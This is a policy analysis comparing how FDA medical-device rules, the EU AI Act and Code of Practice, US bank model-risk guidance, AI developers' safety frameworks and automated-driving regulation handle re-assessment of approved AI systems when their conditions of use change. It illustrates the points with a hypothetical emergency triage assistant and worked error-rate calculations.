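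A predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer get some future changes approved in advance. The plan describes what the manufacturer will modify and how it will assess each modification. A manufacturer that follows its plan can make the change without a new submission, provided the device remains safe and effective. The FDA proposed the idea in 2019, and the first plans appeared in 2020, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Congress authorised the plans in 2022, and in August 2025 the FDA issued final guidance on what a plan for an AI device should contain.

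These plans make it easier to update a device when its conditions of use have changed, but they don't require anyone to check for such changes. They can also allow an update that doesn't perform well enough for current users. Suppose the triage assistant's plan allows a new version if, in a test on 1,000 labelled conversations, the upper end of the 95% interval for the under-triage rate is below 5%. A version passes if it makes at most 38 errors. The manufacturer then reduces the error rate among older patients from 8% to 6%, while the rate among younger patients stays at 2%. The new version would pass with about 28 errors in a sample with the original age mix, but fail with about 44 in a sample of current users. The plan should therefore require a fresh sample of current users for every test.

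In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. The FDA's *Measuring and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence-enabled Medical Device Performance in the Real-World* (2025) lists several causes of decline outside the device, including changes in clinical practice, patients, data inputs and guidelines. The agency acknowledged that companies evaluate many devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict how a device will behave when conditions change. It asked what triggers a closer evaluation, how companies define and respond to a decline, and which methods already work at scale.

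The request imposed no requirements. It also treated "data drift", "concept drift" and "model drift" as names for the same thing. A future rule would need to separate them, because otherwise a company could monitor only the system's inputs and still claim to be watching for drift.

### The FDA's ideas for generative AI devices

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. The US health department told MedTech Dive that the agency had not yet authorised any such device. But Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) counts one authorisation, from December 2025, for a device in which a language model talks to patients but a fixed protocol controls what happens. The accounts may differ only in what they count as a generative AI device. Innolitics is a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared,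 so it has a commercial interest in the rules.

The paper proposes ranking each function by how far it directs or takes action and by the consequences of an error. A strong recommendation to seek emergency care counts as directing action, even if the device adds "talk to your doctor". The triage assistant would therefore rank fairly high. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the FDA would evaluate the finished device as configured for use, not the language model alone. The approved configuration would then include the instructions, filters and search settings.

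Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) describes three possible kinds of monitoring after approval:

- Re-benchmarking: the company periodically repeats the device's tests and compares the results with thresholds fixed in advance.
- Clinician review: clinicians periodically check a sample of real inputs and outputs.
- Drift monitoring: the company looks for declines caused by changes in the input population, the data environment or the underlying model.

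A device maker would need more than one of these methods. If the triage assistant's users became older, drift monitoring would reveal the change, but re-benchmarking on the original conversations would not. Clinicians would then have to review new conversations to find out how much harm the change had done.

The FDA has not decided who should do this monitoring. It is asking how to divide the work among manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals and others, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should make sure their products keep working, but that in her experience they don't always do so.

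A device's manufacturer may not know when a third-party model it relies on changes. The FDA asks how manufacturers should detect such changes, for example through contracts or technical controls. In 2024 Innolitics had asked the FDA whether repeating a test every night would be enough to catch an unannounced model update. The FDA is also considering how much control to exercise over changes in general, from only having the manufacturer document a change in its own quality system to requiring the FDA's authorisation first.

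The paper also proposes a voluntary master file for foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other companies build products on. A model's developer would send the FDA confidential information, and device makers could refer to it in their applications with the developer's permission. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive, compares this to how a maker of gel capsules can tell the FDA what is in them without telling the drug company. According to Innolitics, the information could include the origin of the training data, known failures in health care, test results for subgroups and commitments to announce updates.

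Applied Clinical Trials (2026) explains that submitting a file would not authorise the model for any use, and that each device maker would still have to show that its product was safe and effective. The file would make applications easier to review, but it would protect patients after approval only if the developer kept it current and warned device makers about updates. The FDA asks what would make a voluntary file useful when developers have little incentive to disclose anything.

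### Less evidence before approval, more monitoring after it

The most disputed idea in the paper is that the FDA might accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before approval if the company monitors it more closely afterwards. Innolitics supports this, arguing that a study before approval covers one version of the model and one test population, months before launch, while monitoring can reveal failures that nobody could have predicted. Companies would also spend less before they had any revenue.

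The argument is sound for changes that happen after launch, since no earlier study can show who will be using a device in two years. But a fault present on the first day does less harm if the company finds it before release. Suppose the triage assistant's true error rate is 8% from the start. A weekly audit of 100 conversations would typically take nearly four weeks to show that the rate is above 5%. By then the assistant would have under-triaged about 2,100 of 27,000 patients. If nurses corrected nine out of ten of these cases, about 210 patients would still have the wrong advice.

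A slower release would reduce this harm. If the assistant handled 700 conversations a week instead of 7,000, the same audit would take just as long, but the assistant would under-triage only about 210 patients, and nurses would miss about 21 of them. The FDA could therefore make the exchange safer by limiting how many patients use a device until the first monitoring results arrive.

Several critics doubt that the monitoring would be good enough. Owens thinks current standards are too loose. Kayla Cristales, a lawyer, expects the FDA to rely heavily on companies' own updates. According to 24x7, the American Hospital Association has told the agency that there are still gaps in how devices are monitored in real clinical settings, and it wants adverse event reports to capture problems specific to AI. Lenz notes that the FDA made a similar offer in earlier guidance, which allowed data collected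 after approval to settle some questions about effectiveness. In her experience, the agency has been reluctant to accept that exchange in practice.

The FDA may also lack the legal power to enforce monitoring after approval. The agency states on its page for *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* that the paper does not address whether its ideas fit within the FDA's existing authority. Lenz thinks the proposals for testing before approval probably do, while those for monitoring afterwards may need new powers. In 2024 the US Government Accountability Office recommended that the FDA identify the changes in law it needs to oversee AI devices. Congress later gave the agency 90 days from the passage of its 2026 budget to report what powers it lacks for monitoring devices after deployment. Others argue that current law is flexible enough. If the FDA lowered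 its standard of evidence first and then found that it could not enforce the monitoring, patients would lose the protection of the higher standard without gaining that of monitoring.

Industry groups worry more about the risk ranking. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns that if a small difference in ranking led to a much heavier burden, manufacturers would design products around the boundaries instead of the risks. It also wants the FDA to count the harm from needless hospital referrals as well as missed ones. The hospital's criterion for the triage assistant has no limit on needless referrals, so a new version could meet it by sending almost everyone to the emergency department.

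The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and formal guidance may be years away. The agency published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and the main guidance documents years later.

### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, which include software for screening job applicants and triaging emergency patients. Before putting such a system on the market, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks it against requirements on data, human oversight, accuracy and other matters. Providers of most stand-alone systems carry out this assessment themselves. The approval covers the system as documented, for its intended purpose.

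The EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. It defines a substantial modification as a change made after release that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider determined and documented in advance do not count as substantial modifications. The FDA's change control plans provide a similar exemption.

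An older user population would not be a substantial modification, because it is not a change to the system. If the supplier replaced the triage assistant's language model, that could be a substantial modification if it affected compliance.

The Act deals with changes in the world mainly through post-market monitoring. Providers must collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime to check that it still meets the requirements. Organisations that use the system must monitor it according to the provider's instructions. If they have reason to think it presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. A provider whose system no longer complies must correct, disable, withdraw or recall it. If older people began using the triage assistant, its provider could therefore have to act, even though the change in users would not trigger a new assessment.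 If the provider then released an improved version, that version might be a substantial modification and need a new assessment.

Companies do not have to meet these requirements yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law, Regulation 2026/1744. That law took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. The requirements will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain the requirements and most of the companies' duties. The article on post-market monitoring is in another chapter, but it requires providers to check compliance with the postponed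 requirements, so it can have little effect before they apply.

If a high-risk system is already on the market when the Act's rules start to apply, the Act generally covers it only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline. A private clinic might therefore use an old triage system for years without the Act covering it, even as the clinic's patients change. Significantly improving the system's design would bring it under the Act, which gives the provider a reason to leave it alone.

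### The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

The EU's Code of Practice comes closer to requiring a new assessment when the world changes. Its safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, applies to the most advanced general-purpose models and covers systemic risks, which are large-scale harms such as help with making biological weapons. Companies sign the code voluntarily, as one way to comply with the AI Act.

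Under Measure 7.2 of the Code, a company must give the EU's AI Office a detailed justification of why a model's risks are acceptable and state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. This is much like an assumption register, except that the Code does not require a permitted range, a monitor or an owner for each condition.

Measure 7.6 requires an update when the company has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. It gives these examples:

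- One of the conditions stated under Measure 7.2 has come about.
- The model's capabilities or tendencies have changed materially, or will, for instance through further training, new tools or more computing power during use.
- People use the model in a materially different way or build it into different systems.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one.
- New developments suggest that the earlier tests are a poor guide to real use or that the assessment was materially inaccurate.

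A company has to carry out another full risk assessment if the way people use its model changes, even if the model itself stays the same, or if a competitor's similar model is involved in an incident. It can keep the parts of the old assessment that still apply. If it no longer finds the risks acceptable, it has to take measures such as adding safeguards, restricting the model or withdrawing it.

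A company that deliberately changes a model must finish the assessment before releasing the change. In other cases, such as when conditions around the model change, it only has to finish within a reasonable time after it becomes aware of the problem.

For its most capable models, a company also has to send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months. It can skip an update if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed. It can also skip one if the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances (roughly, what its tools and surroundings allow it to do) have not changed. This last exemption makes the six-month cycle a weak check on changes in use. Suppose a model stays the same while the number of people who use it to plan laboratory experiments grows tenfold. The company could skip the regular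 update, and a new assessment would depend on someone noticing the growth and judging it material.

Companies can send these reports to the AI Office through a secure channel instead of publishing them, so a customer such as the hospital may never learn when its supplier's justification would lapse.

The Code also depends on its lead drafters' assumption that it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. But the AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and hundreds of models may pass that threshold within a few years. The drafters asked the European Commission to correct the threshold and to review the chapter regularly, for example every two years.

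### Models in banks

American banks have the clearest advice on handling changes in the world, but they don't have to follow it. On 17 April 2026 three regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, SR 11-7, with SR 26-2, published as the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Approval covers a model validated for a particular purpose, with its limitations documented. Banks normally validate a model before first using it, although a bank with an urgent need may start earlier if it limits the model's use or monitors it more closely.

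After approval, a bank should check whether the model still performs as expected given changes in "products, exposures, activities, clients, data relevance, or market conditions". Suppose a lender tested its credit model on salaried employees and now lends to many freelancers. If 6% of the freelancers default when the model predicted 4%, the lender could add two percentage points to their predicted risk, an adjustment bankers call an overlay, while it rebuilds the model. The same principles cover models bought from vendors, even when the vendor keeps the code and data secret.

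The regulators also advise banks to consider risks that several models share, such as reliance on the same data or assumptions. This advice could also help hospitals. If a hospital's triage, scheduling and note-taking software all run on the same supplier's language model, one update to that model could undermine all three approvals.

SR 11-7 called for a review of each model at least once a year, but SR 26-2 leaves the timing to the bank. The new guidance is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and regulators will not criticise a bank just for ignoring it, though they can act against unsafe practices or violations of law. A bank can use this flexibility to concentrate on its riskiest models, but also to postpone a review that would probably find problems.

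SR 26-2 also excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing fast. Banks are expected to choose suitable controls for these systems themselves. If a lender replaced its statistical credit model with a language model, the guidance would therefore no longer cover the model, even though its supplier could change it overnight. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the national bank regulator's version of the guidance, announced that the agencies would soon ask the public for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems.

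### AI developers' own frameworks

The largest AI developers also set their own rules for re-evaluation, mostly based on changes in a model's capabilities. Anthropic's 2024 policy, for example, required a new full assessment after either a fourfold increase in effective training compute, which also counts improvements in training methods, or six months' worth of progress in fine-tuning and other ways of improving an existing model's performance. The second condition could apply to a model nobody had retrained, because users' techniques also improve. The policy that replaced it in February 2026 relies more on periodic risk reports and no longer commits Anthropic to pausing development unilaterally.

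OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 covers significant changes in how the company deploys an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it, if the earlier reports on the model no longer apply. The framework also allows OpenAI to loosen its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI announces the change and judges that the overall risk will not rise meaningfully.

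Companies that sign the Code of Practice must define points during a model's life that trigger lighter tests, based for example on time, user access or the computing power used to run it. They must also review their whole framework every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to believe it has become inadequate. These duties fill part of the gap that Stelling and colleagues found in the published frameworks.

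### Automated driving

Rules for automated driving are the most explicit about the conditions in which a system is approved to operate. Under US federal law, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so self-driving software does not need approval before it goes on the road. Manufacturers must still recall vehicles with a safety defect, however the defect is discovered. California also requires permits, for which a company must state its operational design domain. The company then needs approval from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles before extending driverless service to new areas or conditions.

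If fog lies outside a car's approved domain, the car should not drive itself in fog. This protects people without a new assessment, as long as the car can recognise fog. But conditions can also change within the domain, while every car stays on approved streets at approved speeds. A city may begin more roadworks, or a fleet may grow until its remote workers can't keep up, as in San Francisco's power outage. Safety performance indicators could detect such changes, but UL 4600, the standard that requires them, is voluntary.

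California's regulators can step in after incidents. Waymo, for example, has to show the state that its fixes work before its driverless cars can return to freeways. This amounts to a new assessment, but the state required it only after the cars had failed.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes further. Once its main provisions apply, the company responsible for an authorised vehicle will have to make sure the vehicle keeps passing a legal test of safe self-driving in the places and circumstances where it is meant to drive itself. If those circumstances change so that the vehicle would fail the test, the company will have to act even if the software hasn't changed.

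### The regimes compared

Of the American and EU rules covered here, only the Code of Practice and SR 26-2 explicitly list changes in use or clients as reasons to re-examine an approval. Neither would help the triage assistant's older patients, because the Code concerns large-scale harms and SR 26-2 applies to banks.

| Regime | Approved condition | What someone must monitor | Does a change in the world alone force a new assessment? |
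|---|---|---|---|
| US medical devices, current rules | Device as submitted, for its intended use | Adverse events | Generally no |
| FDA discussion paper on generative AI (ideas only) | Finished device as configured | Possibly repeated benchmarks, samples of real use, and drift | Undecided |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Documented system, for its intended purpose | Performance and compliance throughout its lifetime | No, but the provider must correct or withdraw a system that no longer complies |
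| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Model whose risks the company has justified as acceptable | Capabilities, tendencies, affordances or effects, and serious incidents | Yes, if it materially undermines the justification |
| SR 26-2 for US banks (not enforceable, excludes generative and agentic AI) | Model validated for a purpose | Performance as clients, data and markets change | No, but the bank should consider adjusting or rebuilding a model that performs poorly |
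| AI developers' own frameworks | Model with safeguards suited to its tested capabilities | Mainly capabilities | Rarely |
| Automated driving in California | Vehicle within its operational design domain | Whether the vehicle is inside its domain, and incidents | Not automatically, but the state can restrict a permit after incidents |
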